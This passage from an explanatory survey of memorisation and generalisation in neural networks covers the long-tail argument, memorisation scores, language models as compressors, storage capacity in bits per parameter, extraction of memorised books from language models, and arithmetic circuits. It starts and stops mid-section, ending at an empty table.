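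Liu and Lu therefore tried a method that needs no such knowledge. They ranked whole neurons by the largest effect each could have on the output, and kept the top-ranked group that did best on held-out pairs. This improved test accuracy much less than filtering did. Filtering the selected neurons helped further, but fell well short of filtering the whole network. This is probably because a single neuron often holds both a piece of the rule and some of the stored answers, so selecting whole neurons cannot separate the two.

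The rule here is sparse within each neuron, which needs only one frequency, but dense across the network. In networks with at least 513 neurons, each of the 56 frequencies was dominant in some neuron, whereas the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. In the parity experiment, by contrast, a few neurons implemented the whole rule.

### Wrong answers first

At the start of training, the networks fitted wrong answers faster than right ones. This conflicts with the older view that networks learn simple patterns first and noise later, which Arpit and colleagues had supported with evidence from image classifiers.

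Liu and Lu explain the early lead through the gradients, the directions in which each group of examples pushes the weights. The right and wrong answers pushed in partly opposite directions, but the combined step reduced the loss more per wrong example than per right one. This difference was larger when there were fewer wrong answers.

The addition table suggests a further reason. Two correctly labelled pairs that share a number never share an answer, so correct examples interfere with one another until the network finds the rule. A random wrong answer sometimes matches the answer of a neighbouring pair, which makes it somewhat easier to learn. On this explanation, modular addition is an exception because it has no simple pattern for a network to pick up early, such as the features that most photographs of frogs share.

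Liu and Lu also report that a network trained on handwritten digits at first matched more of the wrong labels than the right ones, but their figures are weak evidence that it memorised the wrong labels early. With 5% of labels wrong, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the right ones after one pass through the data. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the nine other digits, a network that names the true digit 2.86% of the time would match about 10.8% of the wrong labels (97.14% divided by nine) without memorising anything. After the second pass, the network matched 46.29% of the right labels, and the same calculation predicts 6.0% for the wrong ones, close to the 6.47% observed. Chance can explain much less in modular addition, where a random wrong answer has less than a 1% chance of being matched.

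The early lead also depends on using all the training data in every step. According to Liu and Lu, the lead weakens and may disappear with small batches, because a step that helps fit the wrong labels in one batch does little to fit those in the next.

### A model with both rules and facts

A good learner would ignore the wrong answers in that experiment, but some exceptions are worth learning. English speakers, for example, have to learn both that the past tense of "jump" is "jumped" and that the past tense of "go" is "went". In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) studied a mathematical task that requires learning both a rule and its exceptions.

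Each input is a list of d random numbers. A hidden rule labels it 1 or −1, depending on whether a fixed weighted sum of the numbers is positive or negative. For a share ε of the training inputs, called facts, a coin toss decides the label instead. The learner sees n labelled inputs but isn't told which are facts. To the learner, the facts look exactly like label noise, but it has to recall their labels as well as apply the rule to new inputs.

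Farné and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to calculate both kinds of error for very large n and d. A learner that uses a plain weighted sum can't keep both errors low. If it found the hidden rule exactly, it would get half the facts wrong, and fitting the facts pulls its weights away from the rule.

A wide network can do better. They analysed networks with a fixed random first layer, which become kernel machines when they are infinitely wide. Such a machine relies on a similarity K(ρ), where ρ is 1 for two identical inputs and close to 0 for two different random ones. Only two features of K then matter:

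- the shared part, g = K′(0), through which each training example affects the output for other inputs
- the private part, s = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0), which affects only the output for the example itself

The shared part can learn the rule, while the private part works like a lookup table with one entry per example. Let λ be the strength of the penalty on large weights. If the machine minimises squared error, it learns the rule best when

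λ + s = g × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

The left side depends only on the sum of λ and s, so private storage can substitute for the penalty. If s alone equals the right-hand side, the best penalty is vanishingly small, and the machine recalls every fact while learning the rule as well as any machine of this type can. If s is smaller, the machine needs a penalty to learn the rule equally well, which makes it forget some facts. If s is larger, it recalls the facts but learns the rule less well.

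With 10% facts, the bracket is about 0.94, so the private part should be slightly smaller than the shared part. With about 2.2 training examples per input number, the machine then gets 20.8% of new inputs wrong while recalling every fact. No learner could get fewer than 20.1% wrong. The plain weighted sum can also reach 20.8%, but only with much lower recall.

The network uses spare parameters to store individual facts. The more random neurons Farné and colleagues gave it, the more facts it could recall for the same error on new inputs. Recall became perfect only above a certain width.

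Even when data are plentiful, a network trained with squared error learns more slowly than the best possible learner. Its error on new inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, so four times as much data halves the error rather than quartering it. Nobody knows whether a network that also trains its first layer could reach the faster rate and still store the facts.

Farné and colleagues tested trained networks on photographs. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were random labels for 1,228 photographs of cars, a fifth of the training set. They trained each network once, froze all but its final layer, and refitted that layer with penalties of different strengths. With a random, untrained network, the penalty that gave the best test accuracy also made the final layer fail to reproduce many of the car labels. With a trained four-layer network, the best penalty for cats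 and dogs still reproduced every car label. This task is easier than the mathematical model's in one respect, because cars look nothing like cats or dogs, whereas the facts in the model look like any other input.

### The long-tail argument

In these experiments, storing exceptions did little or no harm to how well the networks learned the rule. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) went further and argued that a learner often has to memorise individual examples to do well on new ones.

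1. A class is a mixture of many kinds of example. Photographs of birds show different species, in foliage or in the sky, close up or far away. A few kinds are common and a great many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail.
2. A learner can't reliably label a kind it has never seen.
3. In a training set of n examples, many of the rare kinds appear exactly once. Nothing else in the data predicts the label of such an example, so the learner can get it right only by memorising it.
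4. Some of these single examples belong to kinds that make up about 1/n of all data. They are likely to turn up again, and a memorised label will help. Others belong to kinds so rare that the label will probably never be needed.
5. One example isn't enough to tell these two cases apart. A learner that refuses to memorise single examples therefore loses the useful labels along with the useless ones.

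Feldman proved that the expected error on new data is at least

best achievable error + τ × (number of single examples the learner gets wrong),

where τ = E[p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹] and E is an average over the frequencies p that a kind might have. A kind with frequency p appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. So τ is the average frequency of the kinds that appeared once, or in other words the chance that the next input belongs to one particular kind of this sort.

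Feldman gives an example with 50,000 kinds, the second occurring half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 training examples, about 17% are the only one of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/n. A learner that guesses among ten classes for these kinds is wrong nine times out of ten, which raises its error by about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9 ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points. The best achievable error here is about 15%. If all the kinds were common, τ would be negligible and memorising would barely reduce the error.

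The argument also applies to some wrong labels. A learner can detect a wrong label on a common kind of bird by comparing it with other examples of that kind. But when a bird is the only one of its kind in the training data, the learner has nothing to check the label against, so memorising it is the best policy as long as most labels on such examples are right.

The argument depends heavily on step 2. In modular addition each pair appears only once, but a network that has learned the rule does not need to store any of the pairs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

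Arpit and colleagues found that dropout and similar techniques made random labels harder to fit without lowering accuracy on real data, which seems to be evidence against the argument. Feldman answers that almost all their networks still fitted the real training data nearly perfectly but got at most 78% of test images right, so the networks must have been memorising many labels even with those techniques.

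### The memorisation score

Feldman's definition of memorising compares training with and without one example:

score of example i = P(right on i, trained with i) − P(right on i, trained without i).

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. A typical photograph of a bee scores close to 0, because the network would have classified it correctly without training on it. A photograph of a bee labelled "ship" scores close to 1. On average over possible training sets, the mean score equals the gap between training and test accuracy, so a network with a large gap must have memorised many labels in this sense.

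Computing the scores directly would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. Each example was in the training data for some networks but not others, so the researchers could estimate every example's score from the same set of networks.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen images lowered it by 2.6. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 images scored above 0.25. The high-scoring images were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

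If the long-tail argument is right, a memorised example should also help with new examples of its own kind. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of images from the same class, one from the training set and one from the test set. The training image had to have a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and including it in training had to raise the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 0.15.

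| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images affected | Share of test set | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

They then removed the CIFAR-100 training images in these pairs, at most about 2% of the training set. Test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 affected test images it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly the whole drop. The memorised images therefore helped the network classify a few similar test images and made almost no difference to its accuracy on the rest.

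Some of this benefit comes from how people collected the photographs. When a training image raised a test image's chance of being classified correctly by more than 0.4, the two were almost always near copies or came from the same series. But more than 80% of the effects were smaller, and most of those pairs looked alike without coming from the same series.

The long-tail argument concerns a learner that sees an image but doesn't memorise it, so removing the image from the training data doesn't quite test the argument. Differentially private training is a closer test, because it limits how much any one example can affect the network. Feldman cites an experiment in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. But private training also adds noise, which could lower accuracy for other reasons.

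Feldman and Zhang also tested where in the network memorisation happens. They took a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, kept its earlier layers, and retrained only the last layer on random 70% subsets. Only 38 images then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when the whole network was trained on such subsets. The earlier layers had already placed the unusual images close to others of their class, so the last layer could classify them without being trained on them.

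### Later support and challenges

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first test of the argument on language tasks, and found that the most memorised examples tended to be atypical there too. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) extends the argument to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. It concludes that these models must memorise to generalise well when little noise is left to remove, but may not need to when there is a lot.

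Memorised examples can also help with inputs that resemble none of them. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2026), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add up the digits in three handwritten images. Suppose an unfamiliar character appears in the training data once, next to a 3 and a 5, with a total of 20. A network that has learned the digits can infer that the character is worth 12 and use that value in any other sum. The trained networks correctly added two characters that had each appeared once in training and never together. They did much worse if strong weight decay had kept them from memorising the training data, or if they processed the three images as one picture instead of one at a time.

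Not every memorised example is useful. *SoK* (2023), a review, notes that rare examples tend to get high memorisation scores whether or not they help with any test example, so a high score doesn't show whether an example is useful or mislabelled. On CIFAR-100, fewer than 6% of the images that scored above 0.25 were in one of the pairs that Feldman and Zhang found, although the other images may have had smaller effects.

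*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that in distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's predictions, students memorised less and generalised better than models trained in the ordinary way. On one collection of synthetic text, the student memorised 0.0012% of the examples, nearly ten times less than an ordinarily trained model. This shows that a model can do well without memorising so much itself. It is weaker evidence that memorising is unnecessary, because the teacher had trained on data in the ordinary way and could pass on what it had learned.

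Memorising can do harm when the rule a network has learned is a bad one. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues argue that networks often learn a simple explanation that fits most of the data and memorise the exceptions. For example, a classifier might recognise cows by the grass they stand on. If it memorises the few training photographs of cows on beaches, its training error falls to zero, and training no longer pushes it to learn what a cow looks like. To counter this, Bayat and colleagues use predictions on held-out examples to detect memorising, then adjust the training. In Feldman's argument, a memorised photograph would help with other cows on beaches, but only if what the network stored also applies to them.

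The score depends on how the network was built and trained. Feldman and Zhang found that different designs mostly memorised the same images if their accuracy was similar. But *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) found an effect from batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the activity inside a network during training. The study made 10% of the labels wrong and used a variant of the score. Wrong labels had a consistently strong influence on networks with batch normalisation, but their influence varied much more from one example to another in networks without it.

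Near copies cause another problem, which *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) examines in language models. If the training data contain two almost identical passages, leaving one out changes little, because the model can still learn the text from the other. Both passages then get a low score, even if the model can recite them word for word.

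## Counting the bits that language models store

Researchers can count how many bits a finished language model holds about a text, instead of retraining the model without that text. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a simple program can use those probabilities to compress the text.

### Why a predictor is a compressor

The usual method, arithmetic coding, gives each text its own stretch of the line from 0 to 1. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same model, which gives the first word of a message a probability of 1/4. The sender marks off a quarter of the line, say from 0.5 to 0.75. If the model then gives the second word a probability of 1/2, the sender keeps half of that stretch, from 0.5 to 0.625. The three binary digits 100 identify this stretch, which is 1/8 of the line. The receiver divides the line in the same way to recover both words. In general,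 a text with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so better predictions give shorter files.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that training a language model already minimises this number. They compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, grey-scale image patches and recorded speech. The table gives each compressed size as a percentage of the original.

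| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model's own size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used by 7-Zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, compressed images to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%, according to the paper's abstract. The image format PNG managed 58.5% and the audio format FLAC 30.3%. Chinchilla probably had not stored these images and recordings. Delétang and colleagues think it picked up the patterns in each 2,048-byte piece while processing it. The small transformer, which they had trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images.

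The last column is the description length from the first section, L(M) + L(D|M). Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the total is 140 times the size of the text. But the weights stay the same size however much text the model compresses. At the rates in the table, Chinchilla's total would fall below LZMA2's at about 950 gigabytes of text.

A small compressed file shows that the model predicted the text well, but not whether it did so from general knowledge of English or because it had stored that particular text.

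### Separating memorisation from generalisation

Getting a model to produce a text doesn't show that it memorised the text either. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that contains a request for 2¹⁰⁰ and the answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. A model that can do arithmetic will give that answer whether or not it has seen the text. People can also get a model to output almost any string with the right prompt, for instance by asking it to repeat a word a thousand times.

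Morris and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a conference in 2026 as *How much can language models memorize?*, therefore bring in a second model. This reference model stands for the general patterns in the data. They define

unintended memorisation of x = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference, trained model),

where H(x | …) is the length in bits of the shortest description of the text x for someone who has those models. In theory this is Kolmogorov complexity, but in practice they use the length of the arithmetic code, and for the second term they take whichever model gives x the higher probability. Whatever else the trained model contributes counts as generalisation.

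Suppose a text takes 700 bits to write with no model, 200 with the reference model and 170 with the trained model. Of the 530 bits the trained model saves, 30 are unintended memorisation and 500 are generalisation. In the arithmetic example, a good reference model needs almost no bits for the answer, so almost nothing counts as memorised.

### How much random text fits

Random strings contain nothing to generalise, and the reference is exact because the experimenters know how they made the data. Morris and colleagues used strings of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token takes 11 bits and each string takes 704. They trained transformers with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters (weights and other adjustable settings) on larger and larger sets of strings.

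The models stored small sets of strings completely. As the sets grew, the number of bits stored rose to a plateau, which Morris and colleagues took as each model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 strings.

Across all model sizes, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 with 16 bits of memory per parameter (half precision) and 3.83 with 32 (full precision), so doubling the memory raised capacity by only 9%. Individual models ranged from 2.86 to 4.23. These figures are lower limits, since gradient descent may not find the settings that store the most.

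### What happens when real text outgrows the capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web text, again in pieces of 64 tokens, after removing duplicates. Unintended memorisation rose with the size of the training set until the model was roughly full, and then fell. Error on new text began to fall at about the same point, after the peak seen in double descent. They suggest that a model that can no longer store every text separately has to share information between texts, which makes it generalise. Song and Ye found networks that learned modular division with plenty of spare capacity, so generalisation doesn't always require a full memory.

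They also tested whether the models could complete each text exactly from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on very small sets completed every training text. Those trained on the largest sets still completed some, but no more often than they completed unseen texts, so generalisation could account for all their successful completions.

Even a model trained on far more data than it could store memorised a few texts. These tended to contain words that were rare in the training data, and 17 of the 20 most strongly memorised included text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese sequence from a single token. This fits Feldman's long-tail argument.

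### The sum for a large model

Meta trained one version of its Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is

8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits,

or about 0.002 bits for each training token. For comparison, Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia to about 0.66 bits per character. If a token averages four characters, that is around 2.7 bits per token, more than a thousand times what Llama has available. The model can't be holding its training text as a whole, even in highly compressed form.

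But a model doesn't have to divide its capacity evenly. If it stored nothing else, it could hold about 11 billion tokens word for word, which is 0.07% of the training text. A novel of 100,000 tokens would take up about one part in 100,000 of the capacity. We therefore can't infer much from the average about how much of any particular book the model has stored.

### Passages that models can recite

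Some models do store whole books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book, calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, and repeated this along the book. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. This test is strict because a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would reach only 0.5% for the whole passage.

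Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. It reproduced almost the entire *Harry Potter* book from only the first few words of the first chapter.

Commercial chatbots can also produce long passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports these longest near-exact stretches of the same book:

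| Model | Longest stretch, in words |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9,070 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6,658 |
| Grok 3 | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 821 |

The researchers recovered only about 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, a much longer book, with Grok 3, or roughly 3,700 words. Tests that require an exact match can miss memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that had no chance of being reproduced exactly but an 86% chance of being reproduced with at most five small edits. Larger models generally reproduced more.

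The objection that models can produce text they never memorised matters most for short passages. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper criticises a claim that certain models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, because its measure counted any five-word match. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could come from any fluent English writer. The prompts also included detailed summaries of the passages, which may have given away some of the wording.

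Length is only a rough safeguard. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's performance on its training text with its performance on similar text that can't have been in the training data. The paper tests an earlier method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a given sentence. The method got Llama 2 13B to output a well-known quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It worked equally well for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended, so success with this method isn't evidence of memorisation.

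They then tested the model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia. It correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of passages from its training data, and did so about a quarter as often for passages from articles written later. So about a quarter of what looked like memorisation at that length was text the model could predict without having seen it.

For books, the same comparison showed that a model can memorise a passage it would almost never output. With Llama 3.1 70B, a 50-token passage counted as memorised if its probability exceeded a threshold between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. A probability of 10⁻²¹ corresponds to 70 bits, or 1.4 bits per token. No realistic number of attempts would produce such a passage, yet the model assigns it a higher probability than any passage in a comparable book it wasn't trained on.

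Both methods measure memorisation against a baseline for how predictable text is. Morris and colleagues use how well a second model predicts the same text, while Cooper and colleagues use how well the model being tested predicts other text.

### Learning to memorise

A model's capacity doesn't explain how it can store a passage after seeing it only a few times. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) studied this in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, using 100,000 random strings of 100 binary digits, some of which appeared far more often than others. Halfway through training, they replaced all the strings with new ones. Accuracy dropped to chance, then recovered much faster than it had first risen. Their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, stored some of the new strings after seeing them once.

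The strings were random, so the old ones couldn't have helped to predict the new ones, and the model must have learned something about memorising in general. Nguyen and colleagues think the attention layer learns a reusable way to tell strings apart, while the layers of neurons after it store what each string contains. To check this, they took a model that had forgotten the first set of strings and put back its neuron layers from before the switch. The model then recalled the first set better than chance, although its attention layer came from after the switch.

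### How far to trust the figure of 3.6

The choice of reference model affects the results for real text. Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on far more data, including the text being measured. If a passage is so common that the reference model has memorised it too, both models predict it well and the method counts it as generalisation. A famous speech could score close to zero for memorisation even if the trained model can reproduce it word for word.

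The method can also underestimate memorisation when the reference model is much better than the trained one. Suppose a small model would need 130 bits for a text it had never seen, but needs only 110 because it remembers part of it. If a larger reference model needs 100 bits, the measured memorisation is zero. Morris and colleagues note that with their largest reference model, measured memorisation fell partly because the small models were worse predictors on average. Some of the fall may therefore be due to the comparison rather than to forgetting.

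Capacity varies between experiments. With random labels, Song and Ye measured about 0.785 bits per parameter. Nguyen and colleagues got between 0.5 and 1, but they counted a string as stored once a model predicted 90% of its digits. They ignored anything the model had learned about strings below that threshold. In all these studies, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

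Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier experiments trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little. They cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models stored about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. Basareh and colleagues showed their own models every fact up to 40,000 times and looked for the smallest model that could learn them all. The facts were random combinations such as "entity 12, relation 3, entity 407". For N facts, the width of the model (how many numbers it uses to represent each token) had to be about

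2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09.

The required width grows very slowly with the number of facts. The formula gives a width of about 20 for 49,920 facts, and the model needed only 4,617 parameters outside its token table. But the table has a row for every entity, so it grows with the number of facts, and at that size it made up 99% of the model. With the table included, the larger datasets gave between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, with signs of levelling off. The finding that capacity grows exponentially with width is therefore compatible with a roughly constant number of bits per parameter.

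Tuning also affected whether the models used patterns in the facts. In one dataset every relation worked both ways, as with siblings, so half the facts followed from the other half. Thoroughly tuned models could learn these facts at a smaller width than they needed for random facts. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, the models needed the same width for both datasets. A network may therefore fail to compress a regularity because of how it was trained, even if its design allows it to.

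Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models of up to 20 million parameters, and the Llama model is 400 times larger than the largest of these. They also made a related prediction about how well someone could tell from a model's loss whether a text was in its training data, and tested it on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, five of the six predictions were within about 0.04 of the result. The sixth prediction was 0.75, and the result was 0.66. They acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to other designs, data or training methods.

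The conclusion about Llama doesn't depend on the exact figure. Even if all 16 bits in a half-precision parameter stored training text, the model would have less than 0.009 bits per token.

### Memorisation beyond what a grammar allows

With an artificial language, researchers can calculate exactly how many bits a model could save by generalising. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) made up a language of 60 words in six categories of ten (A, B, C, D, E and U). Every sentence has one word from each of the categories A to E, in that order, and a U word at the beginning or the end.

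A model that has learned nothing gives each of the 60 words the same probability, so a sentence takes 6 × log₂ 60 ≈ 35.44 bits to encode. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly still has to choose among ten options for each word and needs one more bit for the position of U, so a sentence takes 1 + 6 × log₂ 10 ≈ 20.93 bits. Learning the grammar can therefore save at most 14.51 bits per sentence. If a model saves more than that on its training sentences, it must have learned which sentences were in the training data.

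Wang and colleagues trained three transformers of different sizes on sentences built from half of the 100,000 possible sequences from A to E. Early in training, the number of bits needed to encode training sentences and new sentences fell together towards the limit set by the grammar. The smallest model stayed close to that limit on both. The middle one gradually came to need fewer bits for training sentences than for new ones, and the largest developed a much wider gap. By the end, the largest model predicted almost any training sentence better than almost any new one, and it had become much worse at predicting new ones than it was earlier in training.

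Even complete memorisation saves only one bit per training sentence. The grammar allows two million sentences, and one million of them were in the training data. A model that had memorised exactly which ones would need log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.93 bits for each, compared with 20.93 bits for a model that knew only the grammar. Memorisation is easier to see in the rising number of bits the model needs for new sentences.

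In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested made-up words that lay between the real ones in the model's internal space. Early in training, a point near the centre of a category worked like a word of that category. Later in training, the largest model still made reasonable predictions from real words, but no longer did so from the centre of the category.

Wang and colleagues present their results as evidence against Morris and colleagues' account, in which models memorise until they are full and only then generalise. The two sets of results may be more compatible than this suggests, because Morris and colleagues compared finished models trained on different amounts of data, whereas Wang and colleagues followed single models through training.

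The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter gives roughly the right order for the three models. Recording which of the 100,000 sequences were in the training data takes about 100,000 bits, one for each. Based on their published dimensions, the models have roughly 2,000, 29,000 and 208,000 parameters, so they can store about 7,000, 105,000 and 750,000 bits. The first has far too little capacity, the second just enough and the third plenty, and they memorised in that order. But Wang and colleagues do show that models with plenty of capacity can still generalise first.

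Nobody can calculate the equivalent of the 14.51 bits for English, because nobody has a complete description of how people produce English. Morris and colleagues therefore need a reference model.

### Training as lossy compression

A language model with arithmetic coding compresses text losslessly, because the code corrects every wrong guess the model makes. Without the code, the model has only its weights, which can't hold everything it was trained on. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues argue in *Learning Is Forgetting* (2026) that training is best seen as lossy compression, which keeps what helps predict the next words and discards the rest.

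They used the information bottleneck, described earlier for image classifiers. At many points in the training of the language model OLMo2 7B, they estimated how much its internal activity revealed about the preceding text and about the text to come. Both quantities rose at first. Then the information about the preceding text fell, and the model moved towards the point where every bit it kept about the past was also a bit about the future. A model with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. In a model with 1 billion parameters, both quantities rose, but the model then drifted slowly away from that point.

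Across 47 models, those with less wasted information tended to do better on six standard tests, with a correlation of 0.52. Information about which of two answers people preferred correlated more strongly with test performance, at 0.76. This suggests that which information a model stores matters at least as much as how efficiently it stores it, though these correlations can't show what causes good performance.

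Conklin and colleagues measured activity, which can be compact even when a network's weights store a lookup table (see the section on image classifiers). They also considered at most four tokens of context at a time. Reproducing a novel depends on much longer stretches of text, so their measure can't distinguish a model that can reproduce one from a model that no longer can.

Description length can explain why a lossy compressor would keep some texts whole. In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat training as a search for a short two-part code, L(M) + L(D|M), with a limit on the model's size. If a pattern takes 1,000 bits to store and saves 1,000 bits each time it occurs, storing it shortens the code only if it occurs more than once, and the most frequent patterns save the most. The model should therefore learn grammar first, then common facts,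 then rarer ones, and random details last. By this reasoning, a novel that appears many times in the training data, in full or in quotation, is worth storing word for word.

Pan and colleagues tested the predicted order on invented biographies, some of which appeared much more often than others. Small models learned only the most common facts, and larger models also learned rarer ones. Even with sufficient training, a small model never learned facts below a certain frequency and made up answers instead.

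Ordinary training differs from this ideal because it minimises only L(D|M) and ignores L(M), so a model with spare capacity can lower its loss by storing random details too. The largest model in the artificial-language experiment did this and became worse at predicting new sentences.

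## How language models add numbers

Researchers could find the Fourier algorithm in small networks partly because those networks learned only modular addition. But a language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text and does it with weights that also serve other purposes. When it answers "36 + 59 =" with 95, it might have memorised the sum or worked it out. To tell which, researchers first have to find the parts of the model that produce the answer.

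### Tracing and testing a circuit

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer as a set of parts that all add to a running total, which is a long list of numbers for each token. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and layers of neurons read the list and add their own results. The model uses the final list to score every possible next token. Because each score is a sum of the parts' contributions, researchers can calculate how much each part directly raised the score of the right answer.

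A part can also matter indirectly, by affecting later parts. Researchers measure this by intervening in the model, most often with activation patching:

1. Run the model on 21 + 17 and record the activity of each part.
2. Run it on 226 − 68, but replace the activity of one part with the recording.
3. Measure how far the model's prediction moves from 158 towards 38.

If changing one part of the model changes its output a lot, the answer depends on that part. Researchers can also knock out a part by setting its activity to zero or to its average over many sums. Both methods can show that a part matters without showing what it computes.

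### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) applied these methods to GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, with 6 to 70 billion parameters. They used only numbers that each model reads as a single token, which for Llama 3 8B means up to 1,000. In that model, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the layers of neurons in the second half of the model produced the answer. When they replaced the activity of everything outside this circuit with its average, the circuit recovered 96% of the full model's performance.

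About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were enough to get most sums right. Many of them responded to a simple pattern. One neuron responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even or when the two numbers were equal.

None of these rules gives the answer by itself, but together they can. Suppose that for 226 − 68, one neuron raises the scores of all numbers from 150 to 180, another raises the scores of all numbers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of all numbers from 140 to 165. Only 158 gets all three increases. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rough rules that work in no particular order.

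The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one pattern. However, a match required an overlap of only 60%, and they had specifically looked for patterns that people would recognise. The knock-out tests are better evidence. Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on sums that fitted the pattern, and had less effect on other sums. The model still got many of the affected sums right because neurons for other patterns also supported the answer.

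On average, sums that the model got wrong matched more of these neurons than sums it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But in the sums it got wrong, the neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

In Pythia, the rules built up gradually during training, and disabling them reduced accuracy at every stage that Nikankin and colleagues tested. They found no switch from one mechanism to another like the one in grokking. But their analysis started at step 23,000 of 143,000, when the model could already do arithmetic fairly well, so the model could have gone through a memorising phase before then.

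### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how models represent the numbers themselves. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. In each model, the activity for a number a was close to a weighted mixture of nine quantities:

a, together with cos(360° × a/T) and sin(360° × a/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

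Each pair of waves places the number on a circle that repeats every T steps, while the first quantity rises steadily. With one circle, the numbers would form a helix, like the steps of a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by adding their angles, as in the clock algorithm. For 36 + 59 the angles are:

| T | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, less full turns | What the total indicates |
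|---|---|---|---|---|
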